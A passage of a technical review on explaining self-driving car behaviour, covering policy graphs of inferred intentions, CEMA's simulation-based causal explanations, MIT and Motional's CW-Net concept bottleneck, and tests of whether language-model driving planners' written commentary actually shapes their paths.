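Montese and colleagues query the graph with three kinds of question. "What do you intend to do?" returns every desire whose intention value reaches 0.5. "How do you plan to do it?" returns the best path to fulfilling a desire. "Why would you take this action?" returns the desires whose intention values the action might raise.

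At snapshot 14, before the other vehicle cuts in, the car has an intention value of 0.993 for staying in lane. At snapshot 20, three seconds later, the car is almost stationary on a lane divider. Its strongest intention is now to change lanes to the right, at 0.589, and the best plan for doing so is to accelerate while turning right, whereas in the recording the car braked.

The software explains braking as a way to further a lane change to the left, because braking has a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Accelerating to the right has the same chance of raising the intention to move right by 0.411. An observer can see that the car braked to avoid a collision, but the analysts had not included collision avoidance in the list of desires. Montese and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to add such desires.

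The software could only explain the braking with a desire from its list, so it chose the one that fitted least badly. Requiring a minimum increase in intention would help. With a minimum of 0.05, for example, the software would have reported that braking served none of the listed desires, and an investigator would have known to look for a missing one.

The same scene exposed a mistake in the nuScenes map. The car visibly starts its lane change soon after joining the main road, but the intention to change lane appears later in the graph. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to a stretch of lane divider that exists on the road but is missing from the map. The method is useful for finding such errors, but an investigator who relied on the graph alone would have got the timing of the car's intention wrong.

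### What the attributed intentions depend on

The list of desires affects results beyond scene 1084. In the thesis, the first list accounted for only about 32% of the driving. Montese then revised both the predicates and the desires, and the share rose to 81.2%. Such revision is reasonable, but a high share does not show that the list is right. For a given graph, adding a desire cannot lower the share, and if the list includes both stopping for pedestrians and ignoring them, almost anything the car does near a pedestrian will appear to serve one of those desires. The definition of each desire matters too. The thesis did include avoiding obstacles, but counted only steering as a suitable action, so even that desire would not have explained the braking in scene 1084.

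Missing information limits what the analyst can define. nuScenes does not record the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues treat every light as red. They estimate that an intention to slow down or stop for a light goes unfulfilled 16.4% of the time, probably because the light was green. An analyst cannot use the graph to distinguish these cases from a car running a red light, which a regulator would most want to find.

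NextIntersection has the opposite problem, because it contains information from the future. The thesis sets its value by checking which way the car went at the junction and copying that direction to the earlier snapshots. The desire to turn left applies only to states in which NextIntersection is "left", so the predicate already contains part of what the method is supposed to infer. This is acceptable when an investigator studies a completed journey, but in a moving car the software would have to get the route from the navigation system.

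The predicates describe the car's surroundings, not its beliefs. People labelled the pedestrians after the drive, and the crossings come from a map, so PedestrianNearby = yes means there was a pedestrian in the road, whether or not the car had detected one. If a car failed to detect somebody and drove on, the method would report an intention to ignore pedestrians. An investigator could easily mistake the car's false belief for a deliberate choice. To represent beliefs, the graph would need the output of the car's perception system, which requires some of the access that the method is meant to avoid.

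It is also unclear whether people or software drove the car. Caesar and colleagues call the Zoe an autonomous vehicle approved for public roads, but when they describe how they collected the data, they do not say which drove it. Montese sometimes refers to "the driver" and suggests that some unfulfilled intentions at stop signs are "rolling stops", a habit of human drivers. If people drove, the graph describes their habits, not the behaviour of a self-driving system. The method would work the same way on recordings from a car known to be driving itself, but readers cannot take the nuScenes percentages as findings about such a car.

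Montese and colleagues have not tested the explanations on users, but they plan to study how the explanations affect trust. An answer such as "a 0.200 probability of an expected intention increase of 0.008" would need rewriting before a passenger could use it. For now, the method seems best suited to analysts who have many hours of recordings and want to know which moments to watch.

### Wanting something and being able to do it

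A low intention value can mean that the car rarely tries to do something or that it rarely gets the chance. Suppose one car has a 30% chance of meeting a pedestrian at the next crossing and always brakes for pedestrians. Another is certain to meet one but brakes only 30% of the time. Both have an intention value of 0.3 for letting pedestrians cross, although only the second is dangerous.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, proposes to separate the two by their "potential intention". This is the highest intention value the car could reach if it always chose the best action for fulfilling the desire, while the rest of the world behaved as it does in the recordings. The calculation replaces the car's usual choices in the graph, P(a | s), with the best ones and leaves P(s′ | s, a) unchanged. The careful car's potential intention is 0.3, so it is already doing all it can. The dangerous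 car's is 1.0, and its own choices account for the whole gap between 0.3 and 1.0.

An investigator would learn more from that gap than from the original value. But it will be hard to calculate in the cases that matter most, because the graph has to contain the results of actions the car seldom took. If the car never braked in a certain state, the recordings cannot show what braking would have done. Montese describes the idea as work in progress and gives no results yet.

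The longer-term aim is to explain how a car chooses between several intentions. Montese uses a framework by Gimenez-Abalos and others called the ladder of intentions, in which each level causes the one below. Applied to scene 1084, it would give roughly these questions:

| Level, from the bottom | Question about the braking | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the car brake at that moment? | Its policy is to brake when a vehicle cuts in |
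| Policy or plan | Why does it have that policy? | The policy serves its intention to avoid collisions |
| Intentions and desires | Why did it form that intention instead of continuing to change lane? | It gives safety priority over changing lane |
| Designer | Why does it have those priorities? | Its designers intended it to |

Policy graphs address the second question, and Montese is now working on the third. The paper suggests that, with collision avoidance on the list, the method might explain the stop in scene 1084 by a high intention to avoid collisions. An answer at the next level would say that the car first meant to change lane and stay safe, then put safety first when it detected the other vehicle. This is a much better explanation for a passenger, but it describes the car's sequence of beliefs and decisions, and recordings of its movements can show at most that it behaved as if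 it had those beliefs and made those decisions.

### Explanations from the planner's own simulations

When the planner is available, an explanation can draw on the purposes that the planner actually uses. Gyevnar and colleagues have built two systems that do this for IGP2, a planner by Albrecht and others. IGP2 estimates where each nearby vehicle is heading, simulates many possible futures, and chooses the manoeuvres that score best on measures such as journey time, comfort and avoiding collisions.

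*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) presents the earlier system, XAVI. XAVI turns the futures that IGP2 simulated during one planning run into a Bayesian network, a graph of how the probability of each event depends on others. If a passenger asks why the car changed lane instead of going straight, XAVI can answer that going straight would probably have been slower because the vehicle in front was likely to move right and leave the road. In tests on two simulated scenarios, XAVI found some of the causes that IGP2's developers had given. However, it gave the same cause whether going straight would have led to a delay or a crash. A more useful explanation would say that the other vehicle slows down to turn, in the case of a delay, or cuts in suddenly, in the case of a crash.

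The later system, CEMA, can give such details. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, explain an action in four steps:

1. Rewind the situation to a moment before the action.
2. Simulate 100 ways it could have continued, varying the goals and routes of the other vehicles, and note whether the car takes the action in each.
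3. To find the purpose, compare the average scores of the simulations with and without the action. The measure that differs most comes first.
4. To find the outside causes, fit a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that predicts the action from what the other vehicles did. The behaviour that predicts it best comes first.

Suppose the car changes lane in 60 of the 100 simulations and reaches its goal in an average of 12 seconds in those 60, compared with 17 seconds in the other 40. If nothing else differs as much between the two groups, the purpose of the lane change is to save time. If the vehicle ahead slows down in 50 of the 60 simulations with a lane change but in only 10 of the other 40, the slowdown is a likely cause of the lane change. CEMA would then answer that the car changed lane to arrive sooner. If the passenger asked further, it would add that the vehicle ahead was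 slowing down.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenarios for which experts had already written explanations, and the causes it found agreed with the experts'. It still found the main causes when the researchers raised the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, and when they used far fewer than 100 simulations. CEMA can also answer "what if" questions. In one scenario, the car pulls out early because a vehicle in a queue has stopped to let it in. According to CEMA, the car would have slowed down and given way if that vehicle had driven on. A safety driver could use an answer like this to predict what the car will do next time.

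They also ran a user study with animated videos of the scenarios. First, 54 people explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones, mixed together, on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the raters did not know which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant. Raters judged CEMA's explanations to be about as good as those of ordinary people who had watched the same videos.

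The evidence on trust is weaker. People who answered the trust questions after rating the explanations scored slightly higher, by 0.11 points, than people who answered them before. But they had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the increase cannot be credited to CEMA alone. Trust also remained low. Several participants said they would have preferred the car to drive more cautiously, and explaining its existing behaviour could not satisfy that preference. The study did not test whether people trusted the car more when it drove well and less when it drove badly.

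Montese and colleagues consider it an advantage that policy graphs can be built without knowledge of the car's design, such as the measures its planner tries to optimise. But without that knowledge, an analyst has to guess the car's purposes. CEMA also chooses purposes from a fixed list, but its list consists of the scores that IGP2 uses to select a manoeuvre. If IGP2 had been driving in scene 1084, CEMA could have rewound to a moment before the other vehicle cut in and simulated futures in which that vehicle stayed in its lane. If the car braked only when the vehicle cut in, and had more collisions when it did not brake, CEMA would have found both the cause and the purpose of the braking without anyone adding a desire afterwards.

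Even so, the explanations may not be entirely faithful. XAVI uses the planning run that produced the decision, but Gyevnar and colleagues say they have no formal proof that XAVI represents the run correctly. CEMA runs new simulations and deliberately raises the probability of futures that IGP2 rated very unlikely. If IGP2 gives one of three possible routes a probability of zero, CEMA gives it (0 + 0.1) / (1 + 3 × 0.1), or about 7.7%. This ensures that the simulations cover every possibility, but an explanation may then depend partly on a future that IGP2 rated almost impossible.

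Both systems also need a planner that can simulate the surrounding traffic. CEMA could use a learned model that predicts how traffic develops, but if the car did not use that model to make its decisions, CEMA's explanations would be open to the same doubt as a policy graph's. In the published tests, the planner had exact information about the position and speed of every vehicle, so it never acted on a false belief about where they were. On a real road, the simulations would have to start from what the car had detected at the time. If they started from a corrected reconstruction of the scene, CEMA could attribute the car's braking to a vehicle it had never detected.

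## CW-Net: naming what a neural planner recognises in a real car

CEMA could find the purpose of a manoeuvre because IGP2 scores its options on named measures such as journey time and comfort. When a neural network does the scoring, the reasons for a score lie in unnamed intermediate numbers. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional created the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, to make such a network score its options through concepts, human-readable labels for kinds of driving situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". They also ran it in a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described the method as a preprint, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

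### The planner before the change

The underlying design is DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) present in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It plans in three steps:

1. Hand-written code proposes candidate paths along the route, usually 50 to 150 of them. Each path includes a speed profile, from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 1.5 m/s².
2. A safety filter tests what would happen if the car followed a path for one second and then braked while the other vehicles braked hard. It removes the path if the car would come within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead.
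3. A neural network scores each remaining path, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The network's inputs include the time to a predicted collision, the distance and speed of the road user ahead, the speed limit, and how abruptly the path changes the car's acceleration. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it by inverse reinforcement learning, which works out from an expert's choices what the expert must have been valuing. They used more than 500 hours of skilled driving in Las Vegas. The score r(τ) of a path τ gives the probability that the expert would choose it:

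P(τ) = exp r(τ) / Σ exp r(τ′)

The sum runs over all the candidate paths. Three paths with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the network until the path closest to the expert's gets a high probability. The recordings don't include the expert's reasons, so the network learns which paths to prefer without learning any reasons it could report.

### Recomputing the score from concepts

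In simplified notation, let x be the scene (the road users, the map and the route) and τᵢ one of the candidate paths. The earlier layers of the network, E, turn these into a list of numbers hᵢ. The last part, the reward layer S, turns that list into a score:

hᵢ = E(x, τᵢ)

rᵢ = S(hᵢ)

CW-Net puts a concept classifier C after the earlier layers and computes a new score from its output:

cᵢ = C(hᵢ)

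r′ᵢ = R(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is a short list of concept scores, such as 0.9 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 0.1 for "close to cyclist". The new scoring step R receives only this list, so hᵢ can affect the choice of path only through the concept scores. This kind of layer is called a concept bottleneck. The car then follows the path with the highest r′ᵢ and shows the concept scores on a display.

Kenny and colleagues froze the original network, so E computes exactly what it did before. They trained the parts that turn E's output into concepts and the concepts into a score. The concept scores had to match labels in recorded driving, and MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million labelled examples. The new planner also had to reproduce the old one's decisions, so that adding explanations would not make the car drive worse.

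They also used a parallel version, in which the classifier runs beside the original reward layer and the original score still determines the path. The display can look the same in both versions, but in the parallel one the concepts don't influence the car.

In the main version, the concept scores work as beliefs because the choice of path depends on them. Intention appears only as the chosen path, which the planner picks afresh in every cycle. One of DriveIRL's inputs joins each candidate path to the car's last second of movement, so the network can learn to prefer smooth continuations, but this does not commit it to stopping. The planner also has no named goals apart from the route. A display that reads "approaching stopped vehicle" therefore gives the safety driver only the belief half of an explainable state. The driver can tell whether the car is going to stop, slow down or steer round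 the vehicle only from the path, if the display shows it.

### The concept with the highest score need not be the cause

In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), one of the Motional engineers behind CW-Net, writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking and the car can report which one. This is too simple, because the planner chooses by comparing paths. Suppose R is a weighted sum of two concepts, with a weight of −3 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and +1 for "moving slowly". The numbers are invented:

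| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Moving slowly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.9 |

The car brakes because the two paths differ in "moving slowly", although the display shows "approaching stopped vehicle" at 0.9. That second concept lowers both paths' scores by 2.7 points. If a tester set it to zero for both paths, the scores would be 0.1 and 0.8, and the car would still brake.

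A more complicated R could make the concepts interact, so that a stopped vehicle makes moving slowly more attractive. Even then, the software would have to compare the chosen path with an alternative to find out which concept mattered. CEMA uses simulations to make this kind of comparison. CW-Net has the numbers to do the same, since it also computes concept scores for the rejected paths, but if it lists the scores for only one path, the reader has to make the comparison.

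### How well it drives and how often the labels are right

Kenny and colleagues found that adding CW-Net's concepts changed the planner's driving metrics by less than 1%. Tomov gives the same figure for the published version, in a comparison with leading planning algorithms.

The concepts themselves were much less accurate. In the preprint, the classifier had an accuracy of 54%. Its recall was 77%, so it missed 23% of real instances, and its precision was 23%, so 77% of its positive labels were false.

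These figures are worse than they may look. If all three describe the same set of judgements, a concept would apply in about 164 of every 1,000. The classifier would find 126 of those, but would also report the concept in about 422 of the 836 cases where it did not apply, roughly half. A program that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of about 84%. If the published figures are averages over several concepts, this calculation is only approximate, and some concepts may be far more reliable than others.

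MIT News says CW-Net can identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings because its training set was large. However, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a news report on the *Nature* article, notes that the supplementary results show errors in classifying concepts.

Part of the error may come from the labels. Motional's data for DriveIRL consist of 11-second scenarios with automatic tags. A scenario is tagged "approaching stopped vehicle" if the car moved towards a stopped vehicle ahead and got within 10 m of it, and "close" if the car was less than 1.7 seconds behind the vehicle in front. At 10 m/s the car covers 110 m in 11 seconds, so a scenario can be tagged "approaching stopped vehicle" even if that vehicle was far away for most of it. If CW-Net's labels work in the same way, some reports scored as false may describe the moment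 correctly, and some scored as correct may be premature.

An incorrect concept can still faithfully explain why the car stopped. If the planner stopped for a vehicle that was not there, an engineer looking for faults would want to know. But a safety driver who checks the display for information about the road would be misled, and with this many false labels would soon stop looking at it.

### Three cases on the test track

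Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. They present three cases in which the display changed what the driver believed about the car.

In one case, the car stopped for parked cars. This case used the parallel version, so the original reward layer determined that the car would stop, and the concepts only described what the classifier could read from the network's numbers. The concepts are therefore weaker evidence of why the car stopped. For example, a classifier could accurately read from the numbers in hᵢ that the car is at a junction even if the reward layer gave that information no weight. The parked-car case can show that a driver learned something useful from the display, but it does not support the claim that the concepts determine what the car does.

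In another case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data, and says the explanation helped the team understand, predict and eventually fix the behaviour.

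This is probably the best demonstration of how a named belief can help an engineer. Someone watching from outside would have blamed the cone, perhaps changed how the car handles cones, and found that nothing had improved. Removing the cone ruled it out as a necessary cause, but did not by itself show that the false vehicle was the cause. Most stops in Las Vegas traffic are behind other vehicles, so the classifier might have learned to give a high score to any path that ends in a stop. The label would then be a consequence of the planned stop, not the reason for it. The researchers could check this by driving past other places where stopping is among the planner's options and seeing whether the same concept appears.

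In the third case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver reasonably concluded that it was stopping for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low. The driver noticed this and became more careful around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a backup system had braked each time.

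Accounts of the fault differ slightly. According to MIT News, the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown, following the *Nature* article, reports more precisely that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the team had not set up the experimental planner to receive cyclists as an input. Tomov also says the car was detecting the cyclist properly. In BDI terms, the planner lacked a belief that the car as a whole had.

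Because the planner received no information about cyclists, it could hardly produce a high score for "close to cyclist" except by picking up on something else in the scene. The score would presumably have been low with or without a cyclist on the road, and it was informative only because the driver could see the cyclist and compare. The low score could also have been an ordinary mistake by the classifier, which missed nearly a quarter of real instances. The driver was right to be suspicious, but only an investigation of the planned paths showed what was wrong.

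The three cases demonstrate that concepts can correct a wrong idea about the car, but they can't show how often a display with so many false labels would mislead a driver instead.

### An explanation of one module

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful" in how it makes decisions, which provides certain guarantees about its explanations. For the main version this is correct in one respect: the new score depends on the concept scores and on nothing else. But the guarantee covers only the planner's choice among the paths it has to score. Several other parts of a car like this can cause it to stop:

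| Part of the car | How it can cause a stop | What the concept scores would show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | It detects a vehicle that is not there | The planner's false belief, but not where it came from |
| Path generator | It offers no path that suits the situation | Nothing about the path that was missing |
| Safety filter | It removes every path except those that brake | Only the concepts for the paths that remain |
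| Learned scoring | It prefers a path that stops | The concepts that the score depends on |
| Backup braking | It overrides the chosen path | The concepts for a path that the car is not following |

The problem with the path generator also arises in practice. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in *TreeIRL* that most of the paths DriveIRL proposes are inappropriate for the situation, and that sometimes all of them are. The safety filter may then reject the whole set. If the car brakes because it has no better option, a sentence built from the braking path's concepts would give a reason that played no part in the decision.

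The last row describes the cyclist case. While the backup system was braking, the concept scores faithfully explained why the planner had chosen a path that led into the cyclist, but they did not explain why the car stopped. CW-Net helped only because the driver noticed that the explanation did not match the stop.

Motional's car also ran the planner's paths through Lab2Car, a wrapper for testing experimental planners on real roads. In *Lab2Car*, Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) explain that the wrapper treats a planner's path as a rough sketch. It uses the sketch, obstacles and other road users to set limits on where the car may be at each moment, then computes a safe and comfortable path within those limits. They tested it with a learned planner called Urban Driver in 1,602 simulated scenarios. When the wrapper only followed the planner's path, the car had 0.057 front collisions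 per scenario. When the wrapper also made the car stay behind other road users, the rate fell by more than four fifths, to 0.010. The planner itself was no better than before, so someone who saw only the car's movements would think much too highly of it.

Heim and colleagues recognise that the wrapper can hide unsafe plans, and suggest comparing the planner's path with the final one to reveal them. This comparison would also be useful on the display. The driver could have read a message such as "Safety system braking: planned path was unsafe" instead of having to infer the problem from the low cyclist score, and the message would not have depended on the concept classifier.

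How much a concept layer can explain also depends on how Motional divides the work between modules. Tomov and colleagues report that DriveIRL needed several takeovers by the safety driver on the road, and their newer planner, TreeIRL, replaces its path generator with a search through possible futures. The search in effect decides whether to slow down, accelerate or stop, and the learned scoring picks the most human-like way to do it. If Motional attached concepts to TreeIRL's scoring, they would mostly explain why the car stopped gently instead of abruptly, because the decision to stop would come from the search. Tomov acknowledges that the planner in the CW-Net tests was an earlier experimental one with "notable gaps", which made it a convenient choice for testing a method meant to expose such gaps.

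### Concept scores can carry more than their names

The other doubt about faithfulness concerns the concept scores themselves. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as a concept layer passing on information about the final answer that the concept labels do not contain. The exact value of a score can carry such information. Suppose the classifier gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a score of 0.71 when there is also a pedestrian nearby and 0.74 when there is not. A person would read both as "probably approaching a stopped vehicle", but the scoring step could learn to use the difference. The car would then be responding to a pedestrian the explanation does not mention.

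Scores like these are a known route for leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes earlier work showing that probabilities can let the final layer use information about other concepts or about the answer itself. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, and that leakage is hard to notice because it does not make the model perform worse.

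CW-Net's results give some reason to suspect that its planner learned to pass the original scores through the concept layer, disguised as concepts. Although 77% of positive labels are false, CW-Net drove almost identically to the original planner. A planner that relied on what the labels mean should have driven noticeably worse. Passing the original scores through would explain both results, and CW-Net's training rewards it for reproducing the original decisions. But the driving metrics may also be insensitive because most driving consists of following a lane, and a false label that applies equally to every path has no effect on the choice, as in the braking example above.

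A further difficulty is that the planner has to rank perhaps 100 paths within a single scene, but a tag like those in DriveIRL's data applies to the whole scenario and is therefore the same for every path. A scoring step that received only the true tags would rate all 100 paths equally. If CW-Net learned from tags of this kind, its choices must depend on differences between paths that the tags do not define. Some of those differences may be sensible. For example, a path that brakes early keeps the car farther from a stopped vehicle, so it could reasonably score lower for closeness to that vehicle. But high average agreement with the tags would not show that the scores vary between paths for that reason.

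One leakage test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces a model's own concept scores with the correct labels. This should not hurt performance if the final layer uses what the concepts mean, so a drop shows that it was relying on something else. Another test retrains the model on shuffled labels, which keep their overall frequencies but are unrelated to the images. A model that still performs well must be getting its information some other way. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes separate scores for leakage about the final answer and leakage between concepts. To apply the first test to CW-Net, researchers would need correct labels for each candidate path, which they could calculate from the recorded positions of the other vehicles.

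Rounding each concept score to yes or no would reduce leakage by leaving much less room for hidden information, but the planner would lose the difference between a vehicle that is probably stopped and one that certainly is. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* reports that De Santis and colleagues at MIT instead limit an image classifier to five concepts for each prediction. They also take the concepts from what the network has already learned rather than having experts choose them. Their method identified birds and skin lesions more accurately than other concept bottlenecks but less accurately than ordinary networks, and De Santis lists leakage as a problem for future work.

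*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving, but without forcing the network's decisions through a bottleneck of a few labels. It breaks down the internal numbers of an end-to-end driving network into a larger set of simpler features that people can interpret, and shows how these affect the score of each candidate path. Changing the features changed how the car drove, which is direct evidence that they play a causal role, and in some cases improved the driving without retraining. However, people have to work out what each feature stands for, and the names they attach afterwards can be as misleading as a leaky concept.

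CW-Net's explanations can still be useful. In the cone case, the concept pointed to a false vehicle that nobody had suspected, and the researchers were able to act on it. But "causally faithful" describes the numbers in the concept layer. It would also apply to the words on the display only if the numbers represented what those words mean, and that remains to be tested.

### What people learned from the explanations

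Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people to test whether the explanations would correct a mistaken idea of why the car behaved as it did, like the safety driver's belief about the cone. Average agreement with the wrong mental model was 5.46 without CW-Net's explanations and 3.37 with them. This large difference shows that people became less confident in a wrong explanation, which is easier than forming a right one.

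The *Nature* version reports different user studies. According to The Rundown, one had nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. The other, on situational awareness, analysed answers from 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared showing the concepts with showing the car's speed and steering. This is a fairer comparison than showing one group nothing, since any extra information might make people watch more carefully. In both studies the explanations helped people predict what the car would do, including during surprising events in the larger study.

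Motional recorded the scenes in these studies on Las Vegas streets while a person drove the car. CW-Net could still compute what the planner would have done, so the recordings are a reasonable basis for questions about the planner, but they don't show CW-Net driving in traffic. The tests with CW-Net running while the car drove itself took place on the closed track, where the team could repeat a scene until the driver understood it.

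These studies all measured understanding or prediction, not whether a safety driver brakes in time, which other researchers have studied with different kinds of explanation. In the cyclist case, the driver had seen the car stop several times before the low score became suspicious, but on a street the first encounter might be the only one. On their project page, which The Rundown quotes from early September, the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. They add that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must not distract them. A simple warning would be quicker to read than "close to cyclist: 0.2", but the software would need a threshold on the concept scores to issue one, and at the preprint's level of precision about three in four warnings would be false.

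## Language models that write down what they believe and intend

Unlike CW-Net, which can report only the concepts its designers chose, a language model can describe almost anything in front of the car. Several research groups now build planners around language models. These planners, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and a navigation instruction, and output a written explanation and a path. The explanation often combines a belief with an intention, as in "slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking". The path may not depend on this text, even though the text resembles an explainable state with an unlimited vocabulary.

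In 2023, the British company Wayve developed an early example, LINGO-1, which commented on driving but did not control the car. Its 2024 successor, LINGO-2, produced a commentary and a path together while driving on public roads (Winter, Engel and colleagues, *GridDriver*, 2026).

### How one model produces a sentence and a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo, an open model with 10 billion parameters, has the usual design. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes its main parts. A vision encoder turns the camera images into numbers that a language model can process alongside text. A language decoder then generates the reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Finally, an action decoder generates the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

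Winter and colleagues' model, GridDriver, can write its explanation before or after it plans a path. An explanation written afterwards cannot have caused the path. The planner can use an explanation written beforehand, but it also has the scene data and may plan from that data alone.

Ordinary training gives the planner no reason to use them. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, prove this with a short argument. Let P(x, c) be the path that a planner produces for a scene x and a stated decision c. The training data contain one expert path for each scene, and the correct decision is read from that path, so the scene alone determines the decision. Call it c\*(x). Now take any planner P and define another one:

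P′(x, c) = P(x, c\*(x))

P′ ignores the stated decision and works out the expert's decision from the scene. The two planners produce the same path on every training example, so they have the same training error. If the text always reads "stop" at a red light and the expert always stops there, a planner can learn to stop for the light without using the text.

An earlier study, quoted in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), proposed that written reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". The study compared models trained with and without reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. This comparison tests whether training a model to write reasoning improves its driving. Testing whether a particular model's words affect its path requires changing the words while keeping the model and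 the scene the same.

### DriveMind: several explanations at once

Many of these models write one explanation and start afresh a moment later. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, the model has to settle immediately on whether she will cross. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, keep four competing hypotheses instead. Each is one or two sentences long and comes with one of four manoeuvres: stop, decelerate, go straight or change lane. About twice a second, a vision-language model updates them by a method based on the particle filter, which tracks something uncertain with a set of weighted guesses:

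1. **Predict.** For each hypothesis, the model receives the old text, the car's last action, its speed and recent path, and the new camera image. It writes an updated hypothesis and chooses a manoeuvre.
2. **Score.** A second prompt asks the model to rate the hypothesis against the image from 1 to 10. The software rescales the rating to a score s between 0 and 1.
3. **Reweight.** The software multiplies the hypothesis's weight by exp(s/β), then rescales all four weights so that they add up to 1. A smaller β gives differences in score more effect.
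4. **Resample.** If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the software draws a new set in proportion to the weights. The model rewrites any near-duplicates as different interpretations, and all the weights become equal again.

Suppose the four hypotheses each start with a weight of 0.25, and decelerating scores 0.9, stopping 0.7, going straight 0.2 and changing lane 0.1. If β is 0.2, a value invented for this example, the new weights are 0.71, 0.26, 0.02 and 0.01. If the next image produces the same scores, the weight for decelerating rises to 0.88 and the weight for stopping falls to 0.12. The effective number of hypotheses, 1/Σw², drops from 4 to 1.8 after the first image and 1.3 after the second. The software resamples when this number falls below a set limit.

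The second update made the model more confident, although an image taken half a second later may contain hardly any new evidence. Shi and colleagues say that the weights express relative support and are not calibrated probabilities, so an overseer should not read 0.88 as an 88% chance. Resampling could also confuse the overseer, because it would return all the weights to 0.25 even though the street had not changed.

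Under the scoring prompt, a hypothesis is rated on how well it fits what the car should do now, so a false description could still score well. For example, "slow down because the cyclist is crossing" and "slow down because the road is wet" recommend the same action, and both could score well even if the cyclist is standing still. A high weight is therefore better evidence that the manoeuvre is suitable than that the description is true.

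A faster controller draws the path about ten times a second. The software converts each hypothesis into a list of numbers and gives the controller a weighted average of the lists, along with visual data. The controller never receives the manoeuvre labels. In one example, a cyclist is near the crossing as the car prepares to turn left, and the final weights are 0.78 for decelerating and 0.22 for stopping. A display could show these figures, but they summarise the hypotheses and do not set the car's speed. Shi and colleagues do not report testing whether changing a hypothesis changes the path.

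They tested DriveMind on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, against the same system with a single explanation:

| Measure | One explanation | Four hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, all routes | 68.5 | 81.4 |
| Routes completed without an infraction | 41.4% | 54.1% |
| Success at giving way | 30% | 70% |
| Driving score at pedestrian crossings | 53.3 | 70.2 |
| Success at junctions with traffic lights | 12% | 4% |

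The driving score rose most at junctions without lights and in encounters with oncoming traffic, where the car has to work out what others will do. This fits the idea that keeping several interpretations helps. However, some of the gain from using four hypotheses may come from considering more manoeuvres, since the version with two scored only 70.0 and its starting hypotheses covered just stopping and going straight. When Shi and colleagues added the method to other driving models, the results were unstable.

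In BDI terms, each hypothesis combines a belief with a proposed intention. Carrying the weights forward gives the car some persistence, but nothing commits it to a manoeuvre. The controller can also act on an outdated belief if someone appears in the half second between updates, during which a car moving at 10 m/s travels 5 m.

### Forcing the commentary to change

Zhang and colleagues tested the link between commentary and driving in SimLingo, a published model that writes a commentary before it plans. They took 9,620 moments from its simulated drives, replaced the commentary with a decision they chose, and had the model plan again. For comparison, they also gave it the decision as an instruction, the way a passenger might.

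| Decision | Path followed the forced commentary | Path followed a direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 29% | 99.6% |
| Slow down | 13% | 94.1% |
| Keep speed | 20% | – |
| Accelerate | 67% | 99.9% |

The average for the commentary is 32%. A planner that ignored the commentary would produce the same path under all four decisions and match exactly one of them, for an average of 25%. SimLingo is only 7 percentage points above that.

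The commentary has some effect. The planned speed at the end of the path was 3.1 m/s higher with "accelerate" than with "slow down", but only 0.5 m/s higher with "keep speed" than with "stop". Removing the commentary changed the planned decision in 13.9% of cases, but rerunning the model with its built-in randomness changed it in 7.3%.

SimLingo can act on language, since it follows instructions almost perfectly. Its training paired instructions with simulated alternative futures, so the same scene could require different paths depending on the instruction. The training did not pair the model's own commentary with alternative futures in this way.

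A passenger could predict the car's motion fairly well from SimLingo's commentary, even though the commentary had little control over the car's path. The commentary disagreed with the planned path in 49.3% of the logged moments, but with the car's actual motion over the next few seconds in only 21.0%.

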